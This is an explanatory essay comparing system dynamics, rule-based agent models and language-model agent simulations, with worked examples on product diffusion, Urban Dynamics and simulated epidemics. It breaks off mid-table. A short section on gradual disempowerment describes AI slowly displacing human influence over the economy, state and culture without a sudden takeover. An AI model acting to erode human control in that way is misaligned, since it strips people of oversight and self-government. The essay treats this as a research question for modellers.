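# Simulating society with language-model agents: a successor to system dynamics?

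## Three ways to simulate a society

A social simulation is a computer model of how a group of people, such as a town, a market or a whole country, changes over time. Researchers build such models because they usually can't run the real experiment. For example, no government can raise a tax in one copy of its country and leave it unchanged in another.

Researchers have long used two methods to simulate societies. System dynamics models a society with a few aggregate quantities that affect one another through feedback loops and delays. An agent-based model simulates many individuals, each following rules the modeller wrote. Since 2023, researchers have also used language-model agents, which are simulated people or institutions whose choices come from prompting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have simulated towns, economies and social networks with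 these agents and used them to forecast the effects of policies.

The three methods differ in where the behaviour comes from. We can see the difference by using each one to model how a new product spreads among 1,000 people.

### One equation for everybody

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created system dynamics in the mid-1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their Kentucky appliance plants rose and fell in a three-year cycle, and the business cycle did not account for it. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff decisions by hand and showed that they produced the swings by themselves. He later applied the method to a city in *Urban Dynamics* (1969).

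For the spread of a product, the standard equation comes from Frank Bass, a marketing scholar who published it in 1969:

dA/dt = (p + qA/N)(N − A)

Here A is the number of people who own the product (the adopters), and N is the number who might ever buy it, in this case 1,000. The left-hand side is the rate at which A grows. On the right, N − A is the number of people who have not bought yet. Each of them buys at a rate p because of advertising, plus a rate qA/N because of word of mouth. The word-of-mouth rate rises with the share of people who already own the product.

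Suppose p is 0.01 and q is 0.4. Nobody owns the product at first, so the first year brings (0.01 + 0) × 1,000 = 10 adopters. In the second year, those 10 owners can talk about it to the other 990 people, so (0.01 + 0.4 × 10/1,000) × 990, or about 14, more people adopt it. Repeating the calculation for each year gives an S-shaped curve for the total number of adopters.

| Year | New adopters that year | Total owners |
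|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 104 |
| 8 | 74 | 284 |
| 11 | 105 | 577 |
| 15 | 55 | 897 |

Most of the vocabulary of system dynamics is in this example. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the rate at which it changes. O'Reilly's *Stocks and Flows in New Product Adoption*, a textbook chapter, draws the problem as two stocks, potential adopters and adopters, with a single flow from one to the other. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting point and either reinforces or counteracts the first change. Here, owners talk about the product and others buy it and become owners too, which is a reinforcing loop. Every sale also leaves fewer potential customers, and O'Reilly's *The Bass Model* describes this market saturation as the loop that limits the contagion. Adoption needs the advertising term to start, even though the term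 looks negligible beside word of mouth. If p is zero and there are no owners, the equation gives zero new adopters forever. isee systems' *Developing a Market Using the Bass Diffusion Model*, an explainer from a maker of modelling software, compares this to a disease with nobody infected.

A delay is a lag between a cause and its effect. Suppose people own the product for a year before they recommend it. As expected, second-year sales fall, from about 14 to about 10. Less obviously, this one-year delay postpones the peak by three years, from year 11 to year 14, and lowers it from 105 sales to 88.

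The method is convenient because it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Anybody can change q and watch the curve move, or trace why sales peak when they do. But the equation averages over people, treating each of the 990 who have not bought as equally likely to hear from an owner. A is 10 even if all ten of the first owners live on the same street, or one of them is famous.

### A written rule for each person

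An agent-based model keeps a separate record for each of the 1,000 people. The rule might be that every year, a person without the product buys it with a probability of 1%, plus 40% times the share of their friends who own it. Somebody with ten friends, five of them owners, would have a 21% chance. The 1% and 40% are Bass's p and q, but the modeller now has to specify who knows whom, and the computer has to draw a random number for every person in every year. The first year still brings ten adopters on average, but one run might produce six and another fifteen. The average of many runs should stay close to Bass's curve if everybody knows everybody, but if people know only their neighbours, the product spreads from street to street.

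The classic model of this sort is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. *Models of Segregation* (1969) distributed simulated individuals over an area according to their preferences about neighbours, and *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) carried the analysis further. James Sakoda published a checkerboard model of social interaction in the same journal that year, but it received very little notice. *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model* restates Schelling's rule that each household, black or white, occupies a square on a checkerboard and moves if fewer than half of its eight neighbours are of its own colour. An even split would satisfy every household, but the moves lead to complete segregation. Someone who saw only the final map would therefore badly overestimate how much separation the residents wanted.

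In the 1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell extended the approach to a whole artificial society, Sugarscape, whose inhabitants wander over a landscape looking for sugar. The inhabitants differ in how far they can see and how much they need to eat, and a very unequal distribution of wealth can emerge even though inequality isn't written into the rules. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) sums up the philosophy in the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it". On this view, explaining a social pattern means showing how a population of psychologically plausible individuals could produce it within a realistic time.

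Epstein adds that the motto does not work in reverse. An absurd set of rules can also grow the right pattern, and several sensible sets may grow it equally well, in which case only new evidence about individuals can decide among them. Hand-written rules make friendships and differences between people easy to represent, and anyone can read them. Their weakness is that a modeller chooses them, as with the 40% in the product rule, and a convincing curve does not show that real people decide that way.

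### Does the extra detail change the answer?

Sometimes it does, and the best-controlled demonstration concerns disease. *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008) compared an equation model of an epidemic with an agent-based version of the same epidemic. Contagion and word of mouth are mathematically similar, and the paper notes that Bass's model belongs to a similar family.

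Rahmandad and Sterman's equation model sorts 200 people into four stocks: susceptible, exposed, infected and removed (recovered or dead). The agent-based version follows each person separately, with the same infectiousness, average contact rate and average length of illness. Any gap between the two models' results must therefore come from who meets whom, differences among people, or luck. Rahmandad and Sterman tried five contact networks, ranging from one where everybody can meet everybody to a ring where each person meets only the five nearest neighbours on either side. They ran each network 1,000 times with identical people and 1,000 times with a mixture of sociable and shy people.

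In the equation, the epidemic peaks on day 48, with 27.1% of the population ill at once. With varied people on a "scale-free" network, where a few individuals have very many contacts, the peak comes on day 44 on average, at 23.9%. Chance encounters alone made a much larger difference. To be 95% sure of coping, officials would have to prepare for a peak between day 4 and day 75, with 4% to 31.5% of the population ill. The total number of people infected was more sensitive to the method than the peak was, reaching 98% of the population in the equation, 80% on average in the scale-free case, and 51% for varied people on the ring.

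The policy test was whether to impose a quarantine. Rahmandad and Sterman assumed that a quarantine costs a fixed amount per head and is worth imposing if preventing the infections is worth more. On the scale-free network, it spared 75% of the population when people were identical and 59% when they varied. If an avoided case is worth $1,000 and quarantine costs $650 a head, quarantine is worth imposing in the model with identical people, where the benefit is $750 a head, but not in the model with varied people, where it is $590. The two models lead to different decisions when the cost per head is between 59% and 75% of the value of an avoided case, and to the same decision otherwise.

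This comparison is between two agent-based models on one network, so it doesn't quite compare equations with agents. But the equation can be added to the comparison. In the equation, contact reduction cuts total infections from 98% to 19%, a drop of 79 percentage points, so quarantine would also be the recommended policy under the equation throughout the disputed band.

An earlier dispute about smallpox came from the models' inputs, although it was easy to blame the equation model's use of averages. In 2002 Edward Kaplan, David Craft and Lawrence Wein used an equation model of an attack on a large city and concluded that officials should vaccinate everybody. Two groups with agent-based models favoured tracing and vaccinating the contacts of the sick, and a third favoured a mixture. The equation model had a city of 10 million people, while two of the agent-based models had populations of 2,000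 and 800. Rahmandad and Sterman recount that Kaplan and Wein then ran their equations with the inputs from one of the rival models and closely reproduced its results.

The model boundary, which separates what a simulation calculates from what it takes as given or leaves out, may matter more than either of these choices. A population model may follow every citizen individually and still take birth and death rates as fixed. Another may treat everyone as a single stock but calculate births and deaths from food, health care and pollution. The first model has more detail, while the second has a wider boundary. In an epidemic, frightened people may stay at home without an order, which makes quarantine less necessary, or they may flee and carry the disease elsewhere, which makes it more necessary. Rahmandad and Sterman conclude that widening the boundary to include such reactions can change results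 far more than splitting stocks into individuals. They quote the ecologist Robert May's complaint about models that convey "a beguiling sense of 'reality' with irrelevant detail". May wrote this in 2004, before language models could add details such as a simulated citizen's conversations.

### A language model in place of the rule

Each of the 1,000 customers now has a persona, a description in the prompt of the person the model should act as. One might be a 58-year-old nurse who is careful with money and whose sister bought the product last month and likes it. The program prompts the language model to decide whether the nurse buys, records the answer, and adds it to the prompts of the nurse's friends. This simulation doesn't use p or q. Researchers have since rebuilt Bass's model in roughly this way.

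*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that many later systems borrowed. It was used to build Smallville, a cartoon town with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, who studies music. A language model can improvise a line for John from this description alone. Keeping him coherent for two days is harder, and most of the design is there to do that.

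It starts with the memory stream, a running list of everything the agent has perceived or done, in plain sentences with the time attached ("Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries"). The list soon grows too long to fit into a prompt, so a retrieval step picks out what matters at the moment. It gives each memory three marks and adds them up:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the agent last used it, so a memory unused for a week keeps about 43% of its original recency score. The program prompts the language model to rate the event's importance from 1 to 10; cleaning the room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales all three scores to a 0–1 range, weights them equally, and puts as many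 of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

The next step, reflection, starts when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The program gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompts it for broad questions they could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to those questions and prompts the model for conclusions that cite the supporting memories. The program adds these conclusions to the stream, where later reflections can build on them. Reflection changed how a student agent named Klaus answered when asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. He chose the dormitory neighbour he passed most often when he had no reflections, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

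Planning keeps an agent's actions consistent over the day. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was a plausible action at each of those times. So the model first outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hour-long blocks and finally into blocks of 5 to 15 minutes. During the day, the program prompts the model with what the agent sees to determine whether the agent should continue its plan or react. If two agents start talking, the model writes each line using the speaker's memories, and both agents can remember the conversation later.

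Smallville included a small diffusion experiment. Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, and five of the 12 she had invited came. News of another agent's candidacy for mayor spread from one agent to eight. In Bass's equation, one could explain the difference in spread by a difference in q, but Smallville has no such parameter, so any explanation has to come from a large number of prompts and replies.

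One contributing cause may have been that the agents were excessively cooperative, which Park and colleagues attributed to the training that makes chatbots helpful. Other agents suggested that Isabella include a Shakespeare reading and a networking event in her party. Neither suited her character, but she rarely said no, and over time she took on other agents' interests as her own. In a simulated market, such politeness would act like a strong word-of-mouth effect that no modeller had chosen.

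Smallville ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and simulating two days cost thousands of dollars. Later platforms have run more than 10,000 agents, according to *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026), a critical survey of the field. But the survey still lists agreeableness among the unsolved problems, along with a drift towards an "average persona", in which agents with different descriptions end up making similar decisions.

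Its deeper objection is that language-model agents have no explicit rules. In an older agent-based model, the designer writes the behaviour down and can defend it. In a language model, the behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters, and the modeller can no longer state the assumptions behind it. Language models also make it expensive to test a simulation in the usual way, by running it thousands of times with slightly different settings. But unlike rule-based agents, language-model agents can respond to things no programmer foresaw, such as a rumour, a new tax or a badly worded leaflet. Taillandier and colleagues would use that flexibility to generate hypotheses but would not yet trust it for forecasts.

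### How to check a simulation

Calibration means adjusting a model until it matches known data. A company with five years of sales could tune p and q until the Bass curve fitted them. A close match can still come from wrong parameters. Rahmandad and Sterman treated single runs of their agent-based epidemic as real-world data and tuned the equation model to fit them. The fit was excellent on every network, with a median R² (a measure on which 1 is perfect) of about 0.985 or more, but the tuned parameters were often wrong. The reproduction number, which is the number of new cases each infected person would cause in a wholly susceptible population, was 4.125 in the original settings. For varied people on the ring, the fitted value was 1.35. Rahmandad and Sterman warn that a model fitted with wrong parameters may respond to a new policy quite differently from the system it imitates.

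Face validity means that a model looks plausible to a reader or an expert, without any comparison with data. Smallville had only this kind of support, since nobody compared it with a real town. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rank interview answers by how believable they were, and answers from the full design ranked above both those from stripped-down versions and those that crowdworkers had written in character. Language-model agents do unusually well on such tests because their models are best at producing fluent talk, and Taillandier and colleagues warn that fluency leads people to overrate accuracy.

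An out-of-sample test is more demanding because it compares predictions with outcomes that the modeller did not use to build or adjust the model. For example, a modeller could tune p and q on the first five years of sales, then check how well the curve predicts the next five. For an equation, this only requires setting some data aside until the test.

Discipline may not be enough for a language model, because its training text may already contain the answer. A match would then be recall rather than prediction, a problem called leakage. If 1,000 simulated households of the 1960s are asked whether they will buy a colour television, the model has already been trained on accounts of what happened. A harmless case occurred in Smallville, where a resident named Yuriko said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *The Wealth of Nations*. Nobody had told her this; it came from the model's training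 text about a different Adam Smith. That error was easy to spot, but leakage in an unemployment forecast would make the forecast look accurate.

### Losing influence to machines

These checks matter most when a simulation deals with something that has not happened yet, such as gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. This could happen without a sudden takeover. Companies and governments could each have good reasons to hand one more task to AI, and each handover would leave the people they used to depend on with a little less influence.

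Such a process might well surprise anyone who thinks about it one step at a time. Modellers call a result counterintuitive when a policy's long-run effect is the opposite of what people expected, or of its short-run effect. Forrester's city model became famous for such results, and a measure meant to keep people in charge of AI could conceivably misfire in the same way. But we have no historical record of a society that has been through the whole process, so modellers have little data to calibrate against and none to hold back for a test. The question is whether simulated towns and economies full of language-model agents could reveal unexpected ways in which people lose influence to AI, or whether they would repeat the validation problems of *Urban Dynamics* with far more lifelike characters.

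## Urban Dynamics and the attempt to validate it

*Urban Dynamics* came out of discussions between Forrester and John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who became a professor at MIT in February 1968 and had the office next door. Forrester had not worked on cities before. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he recalled that the city they modelled behaved much like the troubled companies he knew, where managers' own solutions often kept the problems going.

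### A city that runs out of land

The model has nine stocks. Three are businesses (new, mature and declining), three are kinds of housing (premium, worker and "underemployed", meaning old and cheap), and three are classes of people (managers and professionals, skilled labour, and the underemployed, who include people in unskilled or marginal jobs as well as the unemployed). Businesses and houses pass through their three categories in order as they age, until they are demolished. People can change class, and they can move to or from an outside world that the model does not simulate.

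The city has a fixed area of land. At first each new building makes the next one a safer investment, so growth speeds up. Then the good sites run out, land becomes expensive and construction slows, until new buildings can only replace old ones. By then the buildings are ageing. Old factories employ fewer people, while old houses hold more people because poorer tenants have to crowd into them. A full city therefore drifts towards having too many residents for the jobs available.

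Migration makes this hard to fix. Bartelet's *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* lists five things that attract the underemployed to Forrester's city: the chance of rising into skilled work, vacant housing, public spending per head, available jobs, and programmes that build low-cost homes. The model multiplies the five together. Suppose, for simplicity, that each factor equals 1 and that arrivals and departures then balance. If a building programme raises one factor to 1.25, the product rises to 1.25 and people move in until the product of the other four falls to 0.8, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The city then has better housing but worse prospects, and is no more attractive overall than before.

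Forrester tested four common programmes in his model: jobs for the unemployed (in the suburbs or with the government), training, federal subsidies, and low-cost housing. He judged them by the city's economic health and by their long-term effect on its poor, and rated all four "between neutral and highly detrimental". Low-cost housing did particularly badly because it took up land that employers could have used and attracted more people who needed work. He recommended demolishing slum housing and encouraging new business instead.

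A smaller version of the model shows where such a result comes from. In *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson reduced the city to three stocks (housing, businesses and population) and added a government jobs programme. With the feedback from employment to migration and business construction switched off, the programme worked, and unemployed residents took the new jobs. With the feedback on, unemployment returned, because the jobs drew in more people than they could employ and firms built slightly less now that labour was less plentiful. The model clearly shows how a sensible policy might defeat itself, but whether the policy does so depends on how strongly people and firms respond, which a modeller has to find out from real cities.

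### HUD asks for proof

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) paid for an attempt to validate the model. The main source on it is *Urban dynamics* (Alfeld, 1995). Alfeld directed MIT's urban dynamics work from 1970 to 1975 and was running a system dynamics consultancy when he wrote, so he knew the project well but was also a partisan. He describes a two-year effort funded by a $210,000 grant, with an advisory committee of academics and city officials to judge the results. HUD insisted that the committee include some of the model's harshest critics.

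The committee members had trained in econometrics, the statistical estimation of economic relationships from data. They would not accept any relationship in the model without published data or a solid reference to the literature, and in Alfeld's words "they essentially rejected everything". The modellers asked them to suggest alternative hypotheses to test in the model. HUD answered that the committee's failure to correct a hypothesis it considered weak was not evidence for keeping it. Forrester wrote back that many of HUD's objections rested on the practices of other kinds of modelling.

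I think most readers would agree that HUD had the stronger argument in that exchange, since a critic who doubts a number doesn't have to offer a replacement.

The committee's standard also had a drawback, because a model restricted to published findings would leave out much of what a mayor or a landlord knows about a city. Agreement was harder still because the model ran on a mainframe computer, so committee members could not try out their own ideas, and they didn't trust the modellers to do it for them.

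Meanwhile, the MIT group applied the model to Lowell, a Massachusetts mill town with 12% unemployment. They changed a few parameters until the model reproduced the town's historical growth curve. This calibration was weak evidence for the model because the only hard data were census population counts. The group had only some newspaper stories to show whether the model also matched Lowell's past housing and employment, which the policy advice depended on.

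Alfeld's best example from Lowell is an empty factory that the school board used as a high school for a year and could then have bought cheaply. The board refused, arguing that the town needed the building for jobs, and six months later Wang Industries bought it and brought in 1,000 jobs. Alfeld concedes that too many outside factors affected Lowell's decisions for anyone to isolate the model's contribution. He still says the model helped ("We who worked there know that it did"), but HUD was not persuaded.

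*A Systemic Shift*, a critical history based partly on Forrester's papers, fills in some of what Alfeld leaves out. It dates the contract to 6 October 1972 and gives its length as 18 months. Some HUD officials objected that the model left out the suburbs, where many businesses and better-off taxpayers had gone. Some were also uneasy about demolishing cheap housing whose residents were mostly people of colour. In Lowell, protests had stopped a plan to clear slums for a highway and commercial buildings only months before the contract, and the MIT project was suspected of being another attempt. HUD never extended the contract. Although this history is hostile to Forrester and Alfeld is loyal to him, it relies on Alfeld for the committee's attitude, so the two sources are not independent on that point.

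### Running the model again

Other researchers could test the model without HUD funding because Forrester had published its equations. Gray, Pessel and Varaiya (1972), in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, added rent control, changed key parameters, and varied the labour requirements to explore how much the results depended on numbers set outside the model. Babcock (1972), in *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, looked for bias in the model's assumptions. Babcock then modified the model to fit urban data, examined how the city's equilibrium changed, and recalculated the policy predictions. The recalculation was the important step because a model's numbers can change considerably without changing the policies it supports.

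In one case the advice did change. Rider (1972), in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City*, started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of New York's housing market, using city data on the housing stock, rents, operating costs and returns on capital. In Rider's model, as in Forrester's, restricting new housing and demolishing slums drove the poor out of the city. But it had little effect on the availability of jobs or on upward mobility, the benefits meant to justify it. Rider changed the structure of the model as well as the data, so the different result can't be traced to a single faulty assumption.

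Sensitivity analysis from the same period also showed that minor changes to a few relationships and parameters could produce results quite different from those behind Forrester's policy advice.

### Valid for what?

Forrester argued that HUD had asked for the wrong kind of proof. Officials already rely on vague mental models whose assumptions nobody has written down, he said, so the choice is between those and a model whose assumptions everyone can inspect. He built his from what people in a system know about its structure and how they make decisions, rather than deriving it statistically from historical data. In his view, a model should be judged by whether it suits a particular purpose, and "validity, as an abstract concept divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning".

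That quotation comes from Sterman (1983), *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, which is sympathetic to Forrester but critical of his followers' habits. Sterman agrees that matching history is a weak test, since a modeller can fit any data with enough adjustment. He also repeats Forrester's argument that, even with a perfect model, random events make exact prediction impossible beyond about a quarter of a system's natural cycle, which would be nine months for the three-year employment cycle at General Electric. But he calls historical fit a necessary test, and complains that modellers usually just printed the simulated and historical curves side by side and left readers to judge the fit.

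He proposed two measures. One is the root-mean-square percent error, a typical size for the gap between simulated and actual values. The other splits the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r)s_S s_A

S̄ and Ā are the averages of the simulated and actual series, s_S and s_A are their standard deviations (how widely they vary), and r is the correlation between them. The first part is bias, the second is a difference in the size of the swings, and the third is a failure to move together. An invented example shows why the split is useful:

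| Jobs, in thousands | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 100 | 120 | 100 | 120 | |
| Model A | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Model B | 110 | 130 | 110 | 130 | 100 |

Both models have the same total error. Model A matches the average but misses the cycle, so all its error is in the second part. Model B follows the cycle perfectly but is always 10,000 jobs too high, so all its error is bias. For a study of long-run growth, Model A may be good enough, but Model B is flawed.

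Sterman tried the measures on a model of energy and the US economy. Its simulated private investment was off by 11.7%, but nearly 90% of the squared error came from the third part, because real investment rose and fell with a business cycle that the model deliberately excluded. It is fair to excuse that error on the grounds of the model's purpose. Energy prices had the largest error, at 14%, and most of it was bias, since the model missed much of the fall in prices between 1950 and 1970. Sterman excuses this too, as the result of a simplification that does not matter for long-term policy analysis. That is harder to justify, because the model's stated purpose was to study how resource depletion and rising energy prices affect growth. Judging a model by its purpose is not a test if the modeller can decide which errors to excuse after seeing them.

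So fitness for purpose is a reasonable standard when the purpose is specific and stated in advance. A model meant to start a discussion about land in Lowell needs little more than clear logic, but a model used to tell a government to demolish people's homes needs evidence that the demolition would have the promised effect.

### Five questions for a social simulation

The dispute leaves five questions that apply just as well to a simulated society of language-model agents.

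Forrester wrote that programmes to improve a city can succeed only if they eventually raise the quality of life in the whole country. His model could not be used to test this because the rest of the country lay outside its boundary, so a poor family that left the city disappeared from the results. The boundary also left out housing that people build for themselves. Bartelet notes that because the model multiplies the five attractions together, a complete lack of housing would stop migration. In Manila, people came anyway and built their own, and the slum population rose from 2% of the metropolitan total in 1946 to 49% in 2020.

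*Where do the behavioural rules come from?* Forrester gave cheap housing a normal life of 50 years, which means demolishing about 2% of it a year. *A Systemic Shift* notes that he cited no source for this or his other assumptions. Collins's experience was a source of knowledge, but readers could not check which numbers came from it. Sterman recommends taking parameters from interviews, surveys and engineering data, which might have satisfied some members of HUD's committee.

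Sterman argues that a system dynamics model's match with history can count as a test of its forecasts, because modellers don't normally use the historical totals to set the parameters. The Lowell modellers did use those totals, so their model's match with the growth curve could not count as a test of its forecasts.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues found that urban decay in their small model depends on the assumptions that houses last longer than business buildings and are easier to build in a crowded city. Without these differences, the decay disappears, although unemployment still rises. Both assumptions are plausible, and now that they are explicit, researchers could measure whether they hold.

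*Has the model correctly predicted the effect of an intervention that played no part in building it?* The closest case to a success is Concord, the small Massachusetts town where Forrester and Alfeld both lived. In the mid-1970s Alfeld used simple models to help residents who wanted to stop its growth. The models suggested that limiting housing would do so and would raise prices steeply. The town restricted its utility network and bought land that developers could have used. Between 1970 and 1990 the population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, while the price of a typical three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to more than $300,000. The models were right about the direction of both effects, but most people would expect scarce housing to become expensive, and Alfeld offers no comparison with similar towns that kept building. Forrester's more surprising claim, that demolishing cheap housing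 would leave the poor better off, was never tested even to this extent.

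## Epidemic models whose residents are language models

Navid Ghaffarzadegan, one of the three modellers who reduced Forrester's city to three stocks, belongs to a group at Virginia Tech that has tried replacing the behavioural equation in a social model with a prompt to a language model. This equation sets how strongly people respond when their circumstances change, and it is the hardest part of the model to write. In *Urban Dynamics*, equations of this kind determined how many families moved in when housing improved, and HUD's committee rejected them for lack of published data.

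*Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to readers of *System Dynamics Review*. Its example is an office where workers wear blue or green shirts. Ordinary code handles the contact between workers, and a language model generates each worker's choice of shirt. Those choices depend partly on what colleagues wore the day before, so one colour can become the norm even though the code contains no rule about conformity.

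The tutorial calls models of this kind "feedback-rich". Every answer changes the situation that the next prompt describes, whereas a survey of simulated people ends once they have answered. The modeller also doesn't have to guess how strongly people conform, because the language model generates their behaviour. But according to *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), the tutorial showed that results can change with the wording of a prompt and the order of its parts, which is a reason to publish prompts and test variations.

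In 2025 John Morecroft, another system dynamicist, published doubts about using generative AI to draft models, not about using it to simulate people.

### A town with a newspaper

Epidemics were an obvious next subject for language-model agents. Rahmandad and Sterman had already argued that accounting for people who stay home out of fear could change a model's results more than replacing its stocks with individuals. Many epidemic models still left such reactions out or took them from external data on people's movements.

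In *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*, Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023) simulated an imaginary town, Dewberry Hollow, facing an imaginary virus, Catasat. They invented both names to avoid triggering unknown biases in the language model, GPT-3.5. The names only partly guard against leakage from the training data, because the prompt still describes an airborne virus, scientists warning of an epidemic and daily case counts in the news, and GPT-3.5's training text ran into 2021. We can't tell from the simulation whether the agents are reasoning about a new disease or repeating how people behaved in 2020.

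Every simulated morning, the program sends one prompt per resident. The prompt contains a name, an age between 18 and 64, and five personality traits, each set to its positive or negative version with equal probability. It describes the resident as someone who likes the town, has friends there and works in an office. Depending on the experiment, it may also describe how the resident feels and what the newspaper reports about the virus. It ends with the question of whether the resident should stay at home all day, and why. The residents have no memory of earlier days, because Smallville's memory system would have needed too much computing.

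Ordinary code simulates the meetings and infections. A resident who stays at home meets nobody, and one who goes out meets five others who are also out. If an infected resident meets a susceptible one, the virus has a 10% chance of spreading. An infection lasts six days, so if everyone goes out every day, the reproduction number, R0, is 5 × 0.1 × 6 = 3.

For the first two days, infected residents feel normal but can infect others. They have a light cough on day three, a fever and a cough on days four and five, and a light cough again on day six. After that, they are immune. The program counts a case on day four and reports the day's total, as a percentage of the town, in the next morning's newspaper.

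This closes a feedback loop. More infections lead to worse news, worse news keeps more people at home, and fewer meetings lead to fewer infections. The loop counteracts the initial rise in infections, but with a delay, because the newspaper reports infections that people caught several days earlier.

### The epidemic with and without the news

Williams and colleagues ran the town under three conditions, ten times each, with 100 residents.

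| What the prompt says about health | Residents' behaviour | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The share going out stays constant | One bell-shaped wave that infects almost everyone |
| The resident's own symptoms | Many of the sick stay at home | A lower peak |
| Own symptoms and the town's cases | Healthy residents also stay at home when cases rise | Fewer cases and a lower peak, but twice the duration; one wave or several |

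The first condition is a useful control because it shows that the town behaves like an ordinary epidemic model when the residents know nothing. In the third condition, a resident could decide differently from day to day. One resident, Carol, stayed home when she had a light cough and 0.7% of the town had fallen ill the day before. On another day she went to work because infections were relatively low and she needed the money.

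With 1,000 residents, the epidemic had a single wave when R0 was 3 and several waves when it was 2 or 2.5. The epidemic ended long before everyone had caught the virus. Each of these larger runs took about 80 hours, so there were few of them, but seven additional runs gave qualitatively similar results.

A regression on nearly 67,000 daily decisions shows that residents were responding to the town's cases as well as their own symptoms. Its pseudo-R² (a measure of how much the predictors improve on a guess made without them) was 0.12 with symptoms alone and 0.41 with the town's cases added. Letting the effect of cases level off raised it to 0.46.

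Oddly, a light cough kept residents at home at least as reliably as a cough with a fever. Williams and colleagues also write that elderly residents were more likely to stay at home, but a further regression found no significant effect of age, and nobody in the town was over 64.

The evidence that these residents behave like people is mostly face validity. Williams and colleagues cite the repeated waves of recent pandemics and studies in which people went out less as cases or deaths rose.

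### The same loop as an equation

System dynamicists already had a short way to represent this behaviour. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan use a version with the same four stocks as Rahmandad and Sterman's epidemic. New infections each day are

β₀ × b × S × I / N, where b = 1/(1 + kC)

S is the number of susceptible people, I the number of infectious people and N the population. β₀ is the rate at which an infectious person would infect others if nobody took precautions. C is the number of recently reported cases, and k sets how strongly people respond to it. Without the risk-response term b, this is a standard epidemic model.

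In their city of a million people, β₀ is 0.2 per day and people are infectious for ten days, so each case leads to two others at first. With k at 0.0005, caution changes this as follows, while nearly everyone is still susceptible:

| Reported cases per day | b | People each case infects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The epidemic stops growing at 2,000 cases a day, with no government order and long before most people are immune.

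Adding a delay is enough to produce waves as well. Suppose infections come in rounds, nobody becomes immune, and each round is 2b times as large as the one before. The first three rounds have 100, 200 and 400 cases. If people respond to the current round, cases climb towards 2,000 and stay there. If they respond to the round two before it, they go out too much while cases are rising and stay at home too long after cases have fallen.

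| Round | Cases if people respond to the current round | Cases if people respond to news two rounds old |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 400 |
| 8 | 1,778 | 3,951 |
| 13 | 1,992 | 1,098 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 2,840 |

The last column peaks in round 8, falls to a trough in round 13 and peaks again in round 19. Many rules that keep more people at home after bad news would produce waves too, if the news is late enough. So the waves in Dewberry Hollow are weak evidence that its residents reason like people.

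Itkin (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* by giving Williams and colleagues' prompt to another language model, DeepSeek, and fitting a simple model to its decisions. Replacing the residents with this simple model was enough to reproduce the epidemic, and Itkin attributes the result to a response that levels off as cases rise. More generally, Itkin argues that averaging works when all agents react to the same population-wide figure, as the readers of the town's newspaper do. The error from replacing them with an average agent is then inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so it is ten times smaller for 10,000 residents than for 100. If residents reacted to illness on their own street instead, averaging would discard local differences that matter, and a larger population would not correct the error.

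So the language model mainly adds a source for the response curve. A modeller with an equation has to estimate k from data, whereas Williams and colleagues got the equivalent from GPT-3.5's training text. This helps only if the text-based response is close to the real one. The language model can also respond to facts that k does not cover, such as a resident's personality or savings. An equation would need a new term for each, and the modeller would have to decide at least whether it made people more or less cautious.

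### Changing a verb

In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) tested how much the residents' response depends on the wording of the prompt. They ran each version of the prompt five times, for at most 50 simulated days, in a town of 100 residents, two of whom were infected at the start. They posted the study in August 2026, but its cost figures are from June 2023, and its results describe an early version of ChatGPT rather than current models.

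For each change, they pooled the days from the altered runs with those from the original runs and fitted a curve to the share of residents who went out. In the first comparison, the curve for the original prompt was

share going out = 0.91 − 24.54c + 172.82c²

where c is the fraction of the town reported as new cases the day before. If c is 0.01, about 68% of residents go out, and if c is 0.03, about 33% do. An extra term in the regression measures how far an altered prompt moves the whole curve up or down.

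| Change to the original | Shift in the share going out, in percentage points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
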